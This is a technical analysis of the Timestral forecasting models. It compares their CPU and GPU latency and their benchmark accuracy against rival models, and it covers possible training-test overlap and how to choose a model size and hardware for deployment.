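The representative forecast is an easy case, with one series and three weeks of history. Petralia and colleagues also measured latency on eight threads with longer contexts and more series.

Latency only about doubles as the context grows from 128 to 2,048 steps, although the number of tokens rises from 7 to 67. Fixed overhead again accounts for much of the time. Beyond 2,048 steps, latency grows almost in proportion to the context. At 32,768 steps, the longest context used to train Timestral, a forecast takes 119 ms with the 5M model and 1.3 seconds with the 209M model. Eight cores running the larger model could still update almost 700 series every 15 minutes, each with nearly a year of history.

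Most of Timestral's computation happens outside the attention weights, even though their number grows with the square of the number of tokens. In the 209M model, attention weights add at most 18% to the operation count at 32,768 steps. They would require as much computation as everything else only at about 180,000 steps, far longer than any context the model was trained on.

Forecasting 32 variates together takes 7 to 15 times as long as forecasting one, depending on the model, while forecasting them one after another would take 32 times as long. The 209M model takes at most about 1.7 seconds to forecast all 32 together. Part of the saving probably comes from sharing fixed overhead, which also happens when unrelated series are batched. On a single core, batches of 16 raise throughput by about 70% for the 5M model and 20% for the 209M model, compared with forecasting one series at a time.

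Known-future covariates take longer to process than additional targets. Forecasting one target with seven of them takes 1.7 to 2.0 times as long as forecasting eight targets, even though the model returns a forecast for only one series. The way the software processes covariates is probably the reason, but Petralia and colleagues don't give one. The extra tokens are too few to explain the difference, since each covariate adds three context tokens for its values in the horizon, which raises the total from 536 to 557, or by 4%. Attention over the whole window also adds little time, because attention weights are a small part of the computation at this length. A plant that wants to include production schedules and weather forecasts would do better to time its own case than to rely on the figures for a single series.

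The tests change one thing at a time, so it is uncertain how long the models would take with both a long history and many variates. For a context of 32,768 steps and 32 variates, the 209M model would take about 20 seconds if the variates multiplied the 1.3 seconds by 15, or about 42 seconds if fixed overhead no longer mattered and the time rose by the full factor of 32. Either would be acceptable for an hourly update of one machine but too slow for sensors that report every 10 seconds.

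### Other models on ordinary processors

Some earlier pretrained forecasters also run at a useful speed on a CPU. Yamaguchi and colleagues presented CITRAS-FM as a model for real-time CPU forecasting and tested it on an Intel Core i5-14400F, a desktop processor. They forecast four business indicators of a demonstration online shop for the next four minutes, with readings every 10 seconds, a context of 1,032 steps and 35 known-future covariates. CITRAS-FM took 0.05 seconds and Chronos-2 took 1.79 seconds, both well under the 10 seconds between readings. Chronos-Bolt-Tiny, a small model from an earlier Chronos generation, took 0.06 seconds, but it can't use covariates and so had less to process.

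NXAI also supports running TiRex-2 on CPUs. Podest and colleagues supply example forecasts that run without a GPU by default, but only TiRex-2 Pro, a separate edition, includes versions optimised for industrial computers and other small devices.

Pichler and colleagues, who include developers of TiRex-2, provide the broadest comparison. They tested TiRex-2 against models from Amazon, Datadog and Google on a Raspberry Pi 5, which has four cores and 8 GB of memory. The table shows results for four of the models, with a single patch of history and with 2,048 steps.

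| Model | Parameters | One patch of history | 2,048 steps of history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toto 2.0, 22M version | 22M | 110 ms | 141 ms |
| TiRex | 35M | 100 ms | 718 ms |
| Chronos-2, small version | 28M | 72 ms | 831 ms |
| Chronos-2 | 120M | 262 ms | 4,706 ms |

With one patch of history, TiRex-2 took 120 ms and Chronos-Bolt-base 428 ms. The largest Toto 2.0 model did not fit in the Raspberry Pi's memory.

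The 22M Toto model is close in size to Timestral-28M. It took 141 ms with the same context length as in Timestral's test, but on a much weaker computer. On a server, it would probably be about as fast as Timestral-28M, which takes 31 ms on eight threads and 56 ms on one. The tests differ too much to rank the two models, since Toto's used 32-bit numbers, a single pass and a shorter horizon, while Timestral's used bfloat16 and two passes.

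Operation counts can't replace a direct comparison of speed. By the estimate above, Chronos-2 needs about 11 times as many operations as the 22M Toto model for a context of 2,048 steps, but it took 33 times as long on the Raspberry Pi. Speed on one type of hardware also doesn't reliably predict speed on another. When Pichler and colleagues moved the models from an Nvidia A40 GPU to the Raspberry Pi, latency rose by 7.6 times for the 22M Toto model and by 34 times for Chronos-Bolt-base. Timestral's speed on a small industrial computer is therefore hard to predict from its results on the EPYC.

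TiRex-2 has an advantage when forecasts need frequent updates from a very long history. Because it is recurrent, it can keep a fixed-size summary and add new readings without processing the old ones again. An update took about 120 ms on the Raspberry Pi even after a million time steps, and accuracy did not decline on the longest real series, which had up to 198,504 steps. Timestral's timings all include processing the full context. Without known-future covariates, its context tokens don't depend on later ones, so it could in principle store intermediate results, as Toto can. However, the stored data would grow with the history.

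This advantage has practical limits. TiRex-2 takes in new readings 32 at a time, so with a reading every 15 minutes it updates once every eight hours. Podest and colleagues also list this way of updating as a feature of TiRex-2 Pro, so users of the free version may have to process the whole context each time.

Published CPU timings are harder to find for t0 and TimesFM-3. According to *t0*, t0-beta has 256 million parameters, uses 32-step patches and forecasts up to 1,024 steps in one pass. By the same estimate, it needs about 34 billion operations for the day-ahead forecast, roughly 20% more than Timestral-209M, so it should also be usable on a server CPU.

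Running without a GPU therefore doesn't by itself set Timestral apart. Timestral could still be more accurate than its rivals at a given speed, but Petralia and colleagues don't report how fast any rival runs on the same machine. A useful test would run Timestral-28M, the 22M Toto model and the small version of Chronos-2 on one server, with the same context, horizon and number format, and time Timestral both with and without symmetric averaging.

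Models fitted to a company's own data can be much cheaper to run than any of these. *The Complexity Router* reports that XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, made more than a thousand times as many forecasts per second on a CPU as the pretrained models did on GPUs. In those tests, TimesFM 2.5 made 3.5 forecasts per second on an Nvidia T4, the same rate as Timestral-209M on one CPU core, though the tasks differed. Even the 5M model's 106 per second is far below XGBoost's rate. A company that already maintains accurate fitted models probably wouldn't reduce its computing costs by replacing them with Timestral.

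## How accurate each size is

Timestral-209M has the lowest error of the models that Petralia and colleagues compare on the public benchmarks GIFT-Eval, TIME and fev-bench. Timestral-123M comes second on all three. Timestral-209M leads the best model from another developer by 0.5% to 2.4%, depending on the benchmark and the measure of error. On a fourth benchmark, made up of industrial data, it leads by about 7%, but Mistral ran the rival models itself for that comparison.

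### MASE, CRPS and skill scores

MASE, the mean absolute scaled error, judges single-value forecasts, for which Timestral uses its median. It divides the average error over the horizon by the average change from one season to the next within the context:

$$\text{MASE} = \frac{\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}|y_{T+h}-\hat y_{T+h}|}{\frac{1}{T-m}\sum_{t=m+1}^{T}|y_t-y_{t-m}|}.$$

Here $m$ is the number of steps in a season, such as 96 for a daily cycle in 15-minute data. Suppose a pump's temperature has differed by 2°C on average from its value a day earlier. A model forecasts 64°C for each of the next two readings, and the actual readings are 65°C and 66°C. Its average error is 1.5°C, so its MASE is 1.5/2 = 0.75. Seasonal Naive repeats yesterday's readings from the same times, 62°C and 68°C, so its errors are 3°C and 2°C and its MASE is 1.25. The benchmarks divide the model's MASE by Seasonal Naive's,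 which gives 0.75/1.25 = 0.60, or 40% less error.

CRPS, the continuous ranked probability score, judges the whole range of a forecast. It is twice the pinball loss, averaged over all quantile levels. Benchmarks approximate it with $K$ levels:

$$\text{CRPS} \approx \frac{2}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\rho_{\tau_k}(y-\hat q_{\tau_k}).$$

The table applies this formula, with only three levels, to three forecasts of a reading that turns out to be 66°C.

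| 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles | Pinball losses | CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| 61°C, 64°C, 70°C | 0.5, 1.0, 0.4 | 1.27°C |
| 64°C, 64°C, 64°C | 0.2, 1.0, 1.8 | 2.00°C |
| 50°C, 64°C, 80°C | 1.6, 1.0, 1.4 | 2.67°C |

All three forecasts have the same median, so they would get the same MASE. The forecast with no range has a CRPS equal to its error of 2°C. A moderate range lowers the CRPS, and a very wide one raises it.

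GIFT-Eval uses nine quantile levels, from 10% to 90%, so Timestral's 1% and 99% quantiles don't affect the score. An alert threshold set at the 99% quantile could be badly wrong without affecting the ranking. CRPS also combines the width and reliability of the forecast range in one number, so a good score doesn't prove that 90% of outcomes fall below the 90% quantile.

To combine $N$ tasks, the benchmarks take the geometric mean of the error ratios. If $E_i$ is the model's error on task $i$ and $E_i^{\text{SN}}$ is Seasonal Naive's, the relative error is

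$$R = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{N}\frac{E_i}{E_i^{\text{SN}}}\right)^{1/N}.$$

With this mean, a model with half of Seasonal Naive's error on one task and double its error on another averages 1. fev-bench reports the skill score $1-R$ as a percentage, so higher is better. A skill score of 39.5% means a relative error of 0.605. For probabilistic forecasts, fev-bench uses the scaled quantile loss (SQL), which divides the quantile loss by the same seasonal change that MASE uses.

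### What the benchmarks contain

GIFT-Eval comes from Salesforce, which describes it as 28 datasets with more than 144,000 series. Each of its 97 configurations combines a dataset, a sampling frequency and a horizon length, so the same dataset can count several times. For example, one set of 370 electricity meters accounts for eight configurations, from 15-minute to weekly data.

TIME, published in 2026, has 98 configurations of the same kind. fev-bench has 100 tasks, of which 42 include covariates and another 26 have several targets, so its scores depend more on how well a model uses related series. On both GIFT-Eval and fev-bench, Petralia and colleagues gave Timestral the covariates the tasks provide, though few GIFT-Eval datasets have any.

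The software company Cognite built the industrial benchmark. *IND-Eval* (Haugland, Gulin and colleagues, 2026) contains 187 tasks from nine public sources. Six of these sources are new or nearly new to general forecasting leaderboards: oil wells, offshore drilling, a flow-testing facility, a microgrid, a tablet press and the air compressor of a metro train. GIFT-Eval already includes the other three, which cover electricity transformers, electricity meters and solar plants. On average across sources, 75% of IND-Eval's tasks have several targets, compared with 21% in GIFT-Eval. The six industrial sources also have short horizons, from five minutes to about two days.

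### Scores on the three public benchmarks

Petralia and colleagues give these scores as of the release on 15 October 2026. The GIFT-Eval and TIME scores are errors relative to Seasonal Naive, and the fev-bench scores are skill scores.

| Model | Parameters | GIFT-Eval MASE | GIFT-Eval CRPS | TIME MASE | TIME CRPS | fev-bench MASE skill | fev-bench SQL skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timestral-5M | 5.2M | 0.7049 | 0.4789 | 0.6518 | 0.5445 | 34.54% | 46.19% |
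| Timestral-28M | 27.8M | 0.6780 | 0.4610 | 0.6382 | 0.5344 | 37.27% | 48.42% |
| Timestral-123M | 122.6M | 0.6589 | 0.4476 | 0.6277 | 0.5253 | 39.19% | 50.18% |
| Timestral-209M | 209.3M | 0.6575 | 0.4460 | 0.6262 | 0.5223 | 39.49% | 50.39% |
| t0-gamma | 256M | 0.6608 | 0.4520 | 0.6370 | 0.5340 | 37.99% | 49.42% |
| TimesFM-3 | 331M | 0.6668 | 0.4557 | 0.6398 | 0.5363 | 37.82% | 48.99% |
| Toto-2.0-2.5B | 2,500M | 0.6956 | 0.4759 | 0.6419 | 0.5394 | 32.54% | 44.42% |
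| Chronos-2 | 120M | 0.6978 | 0.4854 | 0.6620 | 0.5563 | 35.50% | 47.28% |
| Toto-2.0-4M | 4M | 0.7565 | 0.5242 | 0.6910 | 0.5825 | 28.04% | 40.71% |

t0-gamma is the best model from another developer on all six measures. Timestral-209M's lead over it is smallest on GIFT-Eval MASE, at 0.5%, and largest on fev-bench MASE, where its relative error is 2.4% lower. In the launch post, Mistral wrote that the model beat the previous state of the art with two thirds of the parameters. That is true of TimesFM-3, but Timestral-209M has about four fifths as many parameters as t0-gamma.

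The smaller models are more impressive for their size. Timestral-28M beats Chronos-2 and the largest Toto 2.0 model on every measure, and on TIME it also beats TimesFM-3, which is 12 times larger. Timestral-5M's error (MASE) is 7% lower than Toto-2.0-4M's on GIFT-Eval and 9% lower on fev-bench.

Timestral-5M has mixed results against larger models. It beats Toto-2.0-2.5B, which has about 480 times as many parameters, on fev-bench, but loses to it on both measures of GIFT-Eval and TIME. Access to covariates is a likely reason, since many fev-bench tasks include them. Timestral-5M beats Chronos-2 on TIME and on GIFT-Eval CRPS, but loses to it on fev-bench and on GIFT-Eval MASE.

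The top-ranked forecasting model has changed quickly. At the end of August 2026, Google Research reported that TimesFM-3 led all pretrained models on the same three benchmarks. By mid-October both t0-gamma and Timestral had passed it.

### How much the extra parameters help

The largest model has 40 times as many parameters as the smallest, and its MASE on GIFT-Eval is 6.7% lower. The next table shows how much the relative MASE falls with each step up in size. IND-Eval has no entry for the first step because Petralia and colleagues don't give the 5M model's score as a number.

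| Step | Growth in parameters | GIFT-Eval | TIME | fev-bench | IND-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5M to 28M | 5.3 times | 3.8% | 2.1% | 4.2% | – |
| 28M to 123M | 4.4 times | 2.8% | 1.6% | 3.1% | 4.2% |
| 123M to 209M | 1.7 times | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.5% | 2.6% |

Each doubling of the parameters improves accuracy less as the models get larger. On GIFT-Eval, a doubling reduces the error by about 1.6% in the step from the smallest model to the second, 1.3% in the next step and 0.3% in the last. The last step is also the smallest increase in size, which further limits its total gain.

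IND-Eval does not follow this pattern. Its MASE falls by about 2.0% per doubling in model size between 28M and 123M parameters, and by about 3.3% per doubling between 123M and 209M. Industrial series may benefit more from a larger model, perhaps because more of the tasks have several targets. The difference could also be chance, since Mistral released only one model of each size and another training run might have given slightly different scores.

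These differences are small in practice. If repeating yesterday's temperatures gives an average error of 2°C, and each model's relative error equals its GIFT-Eval score, the average error would be 1.41°C for the 5M model and 1.32°C for the 209M model, a difference of less than a tenth of a degree. t0-gamma would be within a hundredth of a degree of Timestral-209M.

### How certain the ranking is

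Petralia and colleagues publish the scores without confidence intervals, although the fev-bench leaderboard provides them for skill scores, according to NX-AI. A rough calculation shows why intervals would be useful. Suppose the ratio between two models' errors varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 5%. Over 97 independent tasks, the standard error of the average would be

$$\frac{5\%}{\sqrt{97}} \approx 0.5\%,$$

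which is as large as Timestral-209M's lead over t0-gamma on GIFT-Eval MASE. The 5% is only an illustration. The tasks are also not independent, because many reuse the same dataset, so the uncertainty would be greater than this formula suggests.

Published scores for the same model can also differ slightly. In September, The Forecasting Company reported a skill score of 48.7% for TimesFM-3 on fev-bench, while Petralia and colleagues report 48.99%. That gap is larger than the one between Timestral-123M and Timestral-209M on the same measure.

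The main evidence that Timestral-209M's lead is real is its consistency. With one set of parameters, it is ahead on every measure of all three benchmarks. It also beats each selected rival on a majority of the individual tasks, though that majority could be as narrow as 49 out of 97. The two largest Timestral models are probably at least as accurate as the best alternatives on average, but the exact order on GIFT-Eval MASE is much less certain.

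### Every size on the Pareto front

A model is on the Pareto front of accuracy and size if no other model is both as small and more accurate. Petralia and colleagues plot error against parameter count for both measures on each of the three benchmarks, and all four Timestral models are on the front in all six plots. In the launch post, Mistral makes the stronger claim that "for each model size, no public model forecasts better".

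For the two larger models, the claim follows directly from the scores, because no other developer's model in the comparison is more accurate than either, whatever its size. Seven models from other developers beat Timestral-28M on GIFT-Eval MASE, and any of them with fewer than 28 million parameters would remove it from the Pareto front. The pretrained version of TiRex-2 has the closest score, 0.6777 against 0.6780, but it has three times as many parameters.

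Timestral-5M's place on the front is less certain. FlowState-r1.1, a small model from IBM, has a MASE of 0.7015 on GIFT-Eval, slightly better than Timestral-5M's 0.7049. FlowState has about 2 million parameters according to TS-Arena, a public comparison of forecasting models, but it's unclear whether that figure applies to r1.1. If it does, Timestral-5M isn't on the front for MASE, though it would still be on the front for CRPS, where it scores 0.4789 against FlowState-r1.1's 0.4866.

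Some public models are even smaller. TinyCast, a zero-shot forecaster from raws-labs, has only 146,505 parameters, about a 35th as many as the 5M model. Petralia and colleagues don't include it. It would contradict their claim only if it were also more accurate than Timestral-5M.

The front also compares models by parameter count rather than speed, and the Raspberry Pi tests showed that models of similar size can differ greatly in speed. A front based on latency could therefore include different models, but drawing one would require timing the rival models on the same processor.

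### Fine-tuned and agentic systems

Mistral counts 83 comparable pretrained and zero-shot entries on GIFT-Eval, but the full leaderboard is longer. In *TW3Cast*, Thierry and Rochet (2026) found 129 entries with complete results on 14 September, a month before Timestral's release. They ranked the entries on each of the 97 configurations and averaged each entry's ranks.

Their own system, TW3Cast, came third when they added it, with an average rank of 19.4. It is a router that uses a fixed table to choose a model or blend of models for each configuration. Many of those models are versions of Chronos-2, TiRex and Toto that Thierry and Rochet fine-tuned on GIFT-Eval's training data. The developers of the other seven systems in the top eight classify them as agentic, a label for systems that use agents or language models to generate or select forecasts.

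Single models ranked much lower. The best of the six that TW3Cast draws on, a fine-tuned version of Toto 2.0 with 2.5 billion parameters, ranked 23rd with an average rank of 33.8. Chronos-2 was 44th. Timestral's place in such a ranking can't be inferred from its MASE score, because that score is a geometric mean and depends on how much a model beats the others by, while average rank depends on how often it beats them.

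Some agentic systems are simpler than the name suggests. Racine.ai's model page describes *RacineCast-1* as a fixed weighted average of forecasts from four public models, with no further training. Racine.ai reports that the system ranked first by both average MASE rank and average quantile-loss rank when added to the 7 July leaderboard. Averaging tends to help because different models make different errors. A future blend could include Timestral.

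A newer single model can also be more accurate than an older combination of models. Salesforce reports a MASE of 0.689 for MoiraiAgent, which chooses among Chronos-2, TimesFM-2.5 and TiRex for each task. Timestral-28M alone scores lower, at 0.678.

Leaving such systems out of a comparison of single models is fair. TW3Cast needs training data from each dataset, so its forecasts aren't zero-shot. Both TW3Cast and RacineCast-1 rely on models with billions of parameters, so they don't displace Timestral from the Pareto front. But because they are on the leaderboard, the claim that Timestral is state of the art on GIFT-Eval applies only among single pretrained models, not all forecasting systems.

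### Whether the results are zero-shot

GIFT-Eval divides each dataset into training, validation and test data. Since August 2025, its leaderboard has had a separate "zero-shot" label for pretrained models that did not use the training data. According to Salesforce AI Research's *GIFT-EVAL*, the benchmark's code page, these models must also not have trained on the test data. A model labelled "pretrained" may have learned from earlier readings of the series it is tested on.

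The difference between a model's pretrained and zero-shot versions can be larger than the gaps at the top of the ranking. NXAI submitted TiRex-2 under both labels. The pretrained version has a MASE of 0.6777 and the zero-shot version 0.6973, so the pretrained version's error is 2.8% lower. Timestral-209M's lead over t0-gamma is less than a fifth of that.

Petralia and colleagues don't state which label Timestral has. Mistral calls the models zero-shot in the launch post but ranks them among pretrained and zero-shot entries together. Any overlap between the training data and GIFT-Eval must come from the unnamed real series used in the second training stage.

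If those series included GIFT-Eval's training data, Timestral should be labelled pretrained, and a comparison with zero-shot models would favour it. If they included test data, the scores would overstate its accuracy on new series. Overlap can also happen by accident because, as Haugland and colleagues point out, the same readings may reappear in another collection or at another sampling frequency. There is no evidence that Timestral was trained on test data, but nobody outside Mistral can rule it out.

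Other developers have disclosed more, though none has documented its data completely. Haugland and colleagues checked what the developers of three models had published:

- Amazon's team built the Chronos-2 corpus to exclude all GIFT-Eval test data, but it overlaps with some of the training data.
- NXAI trained the standard TiRex-2 on a mixture that overlaps with GIFT-Eval and also offers a version, TiRex-2-g, without that overlap.
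- Google trained TimesFM-3 on a collection that its publisher describes as free of GIFT-Eval test data, and removed datasets that overlap with fev-bench.

A version of Timestral trained without benchmark data, like TiRex-2-g, would answer most of the question, as would a test on data that did not exist when the developers finished the model. tsfm-ai's *Future-only ranking* uses only outcomes that were unavailable when each model was frozen. In its June 2026 version, which predates Timestral, Toto-2.0-1B came first of 47 models, and TiRex and Moirai 2.0 ranked above Chronos-2. On GIFT-Eval, Chronos-2 has a lower (better) MASE than both. The change in order shows that a model's rank can differ between benchmarks, but it doesn't prove that training and benchmark data overlap, because different tasks may explain it.

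### Results on industrial data

IND-Eval provides a partial check, because six of its nine sources rarely appear in the usual forecasting benchmarks. The paper came out in the same month as Timestral, so Mistral probably had little chance to tune the models to the benchmark. Haugland and colleagues tested Chronos-2, TiRex-2 and TimesFM-3. Petralia and colleagues then reran those three under the same protocol, along with all four Timestral models and eight other models.

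| Model | Relative MASE | Relative CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| Timestral-209M | 0.646 | 0.435 |
| Timestral-123M | 0.663 | 0.441 |
| Timestral-28M | 0.692 | 0.464 |
| t0-gamma | 0.697 | 0.469 |
| TimesFM-3 (Haugland and colleagues' run) | 0.713 | 0.473 |

Timestral-209M has about 7% less error than t0-gamma on both measures, a far larger lead than on the other benchmarks. Even Timestral-28M is slightly ahead of t0-gamma, which has nine times as many parameters. Mistral ran the whole comparison, so an independent repetition would be valuable. Others can do one because the benchmark data and all the models are public.

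The relative errors on IND-Eval can't be compared with those on GIFT-Eval because the baseline differs. Five of the nine sources have no fixed cycle, so Seasonal Naive repeats their latest reading. That baseline is much easier to beat on some sources than on others. In Haugland and colleagues' tests, TimesFM-3 had a relative MASE of 0.354 on the metro compressor but 0.924 on offshore drilling, where it was hardly better than assuming no change. Scores differed by 0.18 on average across sources, while the three models' scores differed by only 0.05 within a source.

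The best model also depended on the data source. TimesFM-3 had the lowest MASE on seven of the nine sources, but TiRex-2 had the lowest on offshore drilling and Chronos-2 on the electricity meters. Petralia and colleagues report only totals and win rates for IND-Eval, so plant operators can't look up how accurate Timestral was on the source most like their plant. The win rates count every task equally, and 75 of the 187 tasks come from the tablet press.

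Separate scores would also help readers judge whether overlap between training and test data affected the results. Haugland and colleagues found no sign that the developers of Chronos-2, TiRex-2 or TimesFM-3 had trained on the six industrial sources, so they recalculated the totals for those sources alone. TimesFM-3 still led, with a MASE of 0.674. The researchers did not check Timestral, and Mistral could have trained on at least five of the six sources, which were public by 2023.

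The synthetic training data may explain part of the large lead. In a separate experiment, Haugland and colleagues trained one small network on three kinds of synthetic series: those from a general generator, those from a version that added oscillations like those of connected springs, and an equal mixture of the two. They tested it on two types of unstable flow in oil wells. The table shows relative MASE, and its last column covers the 54 GIFT-Eval tasks with a single target.

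| Training series | Severe slugging | Flow instability | GIFT-Eval, single targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 0.703 | 0.714 | 0.794 |
| With oscillations | 0.668 | 0.698 | 1.137 |
| Equal mixture | 0.639 | 0.677 | 0.826 |

Adding oscillating series to the training data improved accuracy on the oil wells, but a model trained only on those series did worse than Seasonal Naive on GIFT-Eval. The model trained on a mixture did best on the wells and was only slightly less accurate elsewhere. Each version was trained only once, so the smaller differences are uncertain. Mistral's generators could give Timestral a similar advantage on industrial data if they produce many smooth, slowly changing series, but Mistral has not published enough about them to tell.

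### Tests by people outside Mistral

In slabb's small Paris weather test, the 209M model beat every baseline when given three years of history, but not when given only one summer. The test used fresh data, which the training set is unlikely to contain. The baselines were simple rules that fit in one line of code, so the test provides no evidence on whether Timestral is better than t0-gamma or TimesFM-3.

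slabb also found that the 5M model matched the 209M model. The carbon-intensity test in the Nordic zones also found almost no difference between the two sizes. Both results are compatible with the benchmarks, where the gap between the two sizes is 4% to 8% on average over about a hundred tasks and can easily disappear on a single one. In Paris, the length of the history mattered far more than the size of the model.

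## Choosing and deploying a size instead of a larger model

On most series, the Timestral models differ so little in accuracy that an operator can choose among them based on how many series there are, how soon the forecasts are needed and how serious an error would be. All four are small enough to run on the computer that already stores the data, so a company doesn't have to buy separate hardware or trust an outside provider with its readings.

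### Running the model beside the data

The parameter files are 21 MB for the 5M model, 111 MB for the 28M, 490 MB for the 123M and 837 MB for the 209M. Any of them fits on a memory stick, so a technician can carry one, along with the inference code and the software libraries it needs, into a plant whose control network has no internet connection. The readings then stay on site, a broken network link doesn't stop the forecasts, and the model stays the same until the operator replaces the file.

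A model uses more memory when running than its file takes up on disk, though Petralia and colleagues don't report how much. If 32 separate processes each load the 209M model, the parameters alone take 27 GB, or 13 GB in bfloat16, so the processes should share one copy where possible.

The alternative is a hosted forecaster, which runs on the provider's hardware. Nixtla's *TimeGPT 2 mini*, a compact version of TimeGPT-2, is available as a managed deployment on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. It offers probabilistic forecasts, covariates, anomaly detection and fine-tuning. For a company with nobody to install and monitor a model, a managed deployment may be worth more than a small gain in accuracy.

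However, the user has to send the history to the provider. For 100,000 series with 2,048 readings each, that is 205 million numbers, or about 0.8 GB in 32-bit format. If the service stores nothing between requests, updating every 15 minutes means sending 79 GB a day. A retailer that forecasts 100,000 products once a night from two years of daily sales would send only 0.3 GB, so whether the sales figures may leave the company at all probably matters more than the amount of data.

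### What a larger model would add

The parameters of Toto-2.0-2.5B take up about 10 GB in 32-bit format, which an ordinary server can hold, but speed is a problem on a CPU. By the operation counts used earlier for Timestral, one CPU core would need about 1.7 seconds for a day-ahead forecast, so forecasting 100,000 series every 15 minutes would take nearly 190 cores. At the rate *A Verifier from the Past* reports, one H100 would need about five minutes per update.

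Since Timestral-28M is more accurate on the three public benchmarks, that hardware makes sense only in special cases, and monitoring computer systems may be one. Khwaja and colleagues trained Toto 2.0 partly on monitoring data and tested it on BOOM, Datadog's benchmark of measurements such as memory use and error rates. The largest Toto model had an average CRPS rank of 3.88, and even the 4M model, at 7.17, ranked slightly ahead of Chronos-2, at 7.39. Petralia and colleagues report no BOOM results for Timestral, so somebody who runs many servers should test both families, starting with the small versions of Toto.

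TimesFM-3 is much closer to Timestral in size, at about 1.3 GB in 32-bit format. Switching from it to Timestral-209M would lower MASE by only 1% to 3% on the public benchmarks, which may not be worth the work for a company that already runs TimesFM-3.

A forecaster built on a language model can use information that the four Timestral models can't take as input. *OpenTSLM TeeMoE* (Chen, Stoffregen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with about 40 billion parameters, 27 billion of them in a language model. At 16 bits per parameter, the system takes up about 80 GB. The language model runs twice for each request, first to choose which of its three sets of specialised adjustments to use and then to produce the answer. For ordinary numerical forecasts, it corrects a combined forecast from 13 other models.

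That correction adds little on GIFT-Eval, where the combined forecast had an average MASE rank of 20.66 before the language model changed it and 19.99 afterwards. TimesFM-3 alone had 29.2, so most of the gain came from combining models. The system had a much lower error than numerical models on Context is Key, a benchmark in which a written description gives information missing from the history, such as a planned intervention. It scored 0.115, while combinations of numerical models, which received only the history, scored between 0.283 and 0.292.

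Using text in this way takes a great deal of computation. The system writes each forecast as timestamps and values, and Chen and colleagues sampled 25 forecasts per task to estimate uncertainty. Even if each of 96 values took only one token, 25 forecasts would take 2,400 tokens, at about 54 billion operations per token. That is more than 2,000 times the computation Timestral-209M needs for the same horizon. An operator who can turn the text into a covariate, such as a series that equals 1 during a planned shutdown, gets part of the benefit with a tiny fraction of the computation.

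### How many cores a fleet of series needs

Suppose a company wants new forecasts for 100,000 series every 15 minutes. That is

$$\frac{100{,}000}{900\ \text{s}} \approx 111\ \text{series per second}.$$

One core makes 106 day-ahead forecasts per second with the 5M model, so the company needs two cores. With the 209M model, one core makes 3.5 per second, so the company needs 32 cores. The table also gives the time for one full update on an H100 and on the 48-core server used in the timing test. The server times assume that throughput rises in proportion to the number of cores.

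| Model | Cores for a 15-minute cycle | Update on 48 cores | Update on one H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timestral-5M | 2 | 20 s | 5 s |
| Timestral-28M | 5 | 87 s | 9 s |
| Timestral-123M | 19 | 5.9 min | 20 s |
| Timestral-209M | 32 | 9.9 min | 27 s |

These core counts are minimums. With 32 cores, the 209M model would finish only about seven seconds before the next readings arrived. A company that wants forecasts sooner, or expects to add sensors, should plan for about twice as many cores. Increasing the history from 2,048 to 32,768 readings per series makes the 209M model's latency more than 11 times as high, so the same fleet would need several hundred cores.

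### When a GPU becomes the better choice

An H100 running the 209M model for this fleet would be busy for 27 seconds in every 900, or 3% of the time. Whether it is still the cheaper option depends on prices. If a GPU costs as much per hour as $r$ CPU cores, each core forecasts $c$ series per second and the company has $D$ seconds for each update, the costs are equal at

$$N = r\,c\,D$$

series. Suppose an H100 costs as much as 100 cores. With a 15-minute cycle, the GPU becomes cheaper above 315,000 series for the 209M model, but only above 9.5 million for the 5M model. These figures scale directly with the assumed price ratio, so a reader can substitute current prices. There is also an upper limit. One H100 does the work of about 180 cores with the 5M model, so if it costs more than 180 cores, the CPU is cheaper at any volume. With the 209M model, the limit is about 1,040 cores.

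A short deadline can justify a GPU at much lower volumes. If all 100,000 forecasts have to be ready within a minute, the 209M model needs 477 cores or one H100. But the 5M model can meet the same deadline with 16 cores, so a company should check whether a smaller model is accurate enough before buying a GPU.

A GPU is much less compelling for a single urgent forecast. The 209M model takes 113 ms on eight CPU threads, and Petralia and colleagues don't report how long an H100 takes to make one forecast on its own.

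### A rule for choosing among the four sizes

1. Divide the number of series by the time allowed, work out the cores for each size and double them. Rule out any size that needs more than the available hardware.
2. Test the remaining sizes on a few hundred of the company's own series, alongside a simple rule such as repeating last week's values.
3. Starting from the smallest, move up a size only if the reduction in error is worth more than the extra cores.

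A company that hasn't run the test yet can sensibly start with the 28M model. In the example above, moving from 5M to 28M takes three more cores and lowers MASE on GIFT-Eval by 3.8%. Moving to 123M takes 14 more cores and lowers it a further 2.8%, while moving to 209M takes another 13 and lowers it only 0.2%. On industrial series, that last step lowered MASE by 2.6%.

The value of accuracy varies far more between uses than the cost of the cores does. If an electricity supplier pays €1 million a year in penalties for forecasting errors, and the penalties fall in proportion to the error, reducing the error by 2.8% saves €28,000 a year, which is probably several times the cost of 14 cores. Even three extra cores are wasted on a dashboard that nobody uses to make decisions.

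In a plant with 100 machines, each with 32 correlated sensors that the model forecasts together, the largest model (209M) takes at most 1.7 seconds per machine on eight threads, or 170 seconds for the whole plant. If the forecasts update every 15 minutes, the eight cores are idle four fifths of the time. There is no hardware reason to choose a smaller model in that case, and the industrial results suggest that the largest model's extra accuracy may be useful here. Updating every 10 seconds would take 136 cores with the 209M model and 24 with the 5M model. But those 24 cores could also run the 209M model once a minute, which may be better if the forecast covers the next few hours.

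A retailer with one million combinations of product and shop, and four hours each night to forecast them, needs about 69 forecasts per second. That takes 1, 3, 12 or 20 cores, depending on the model, without headroom. The first step of the rule therefore doesn't exclude any size. The retailer's problem is that many of its sales histories are short. A product launched eight weeks ago has 56 daily sales figures, fewer than two patches, and no model can infer its Christmas sales from those.

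The retailer should probably start with the 28M model and focus on covariates. It could supply the whole product category's sales from 52 weeks earlier as a known-future covariate, because it already has those numbers for every day of the forecast. They contain the yearly pattern that the new product's own history lacks. Petralia and colleagues don't test this use, so the retailer would have to compare forecasts with and without the extra series.

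### Too little history to reveal a season

The retailer's problem can also occur with much longer histories. A history must cover at least one full cycle to include a seasonal pattern, and preferably two or more so that the model can distinguish the pattern from a one-off event. In the Paris weather test, Timestral-209M did worse than a one-line rule when its history covered a single summer.

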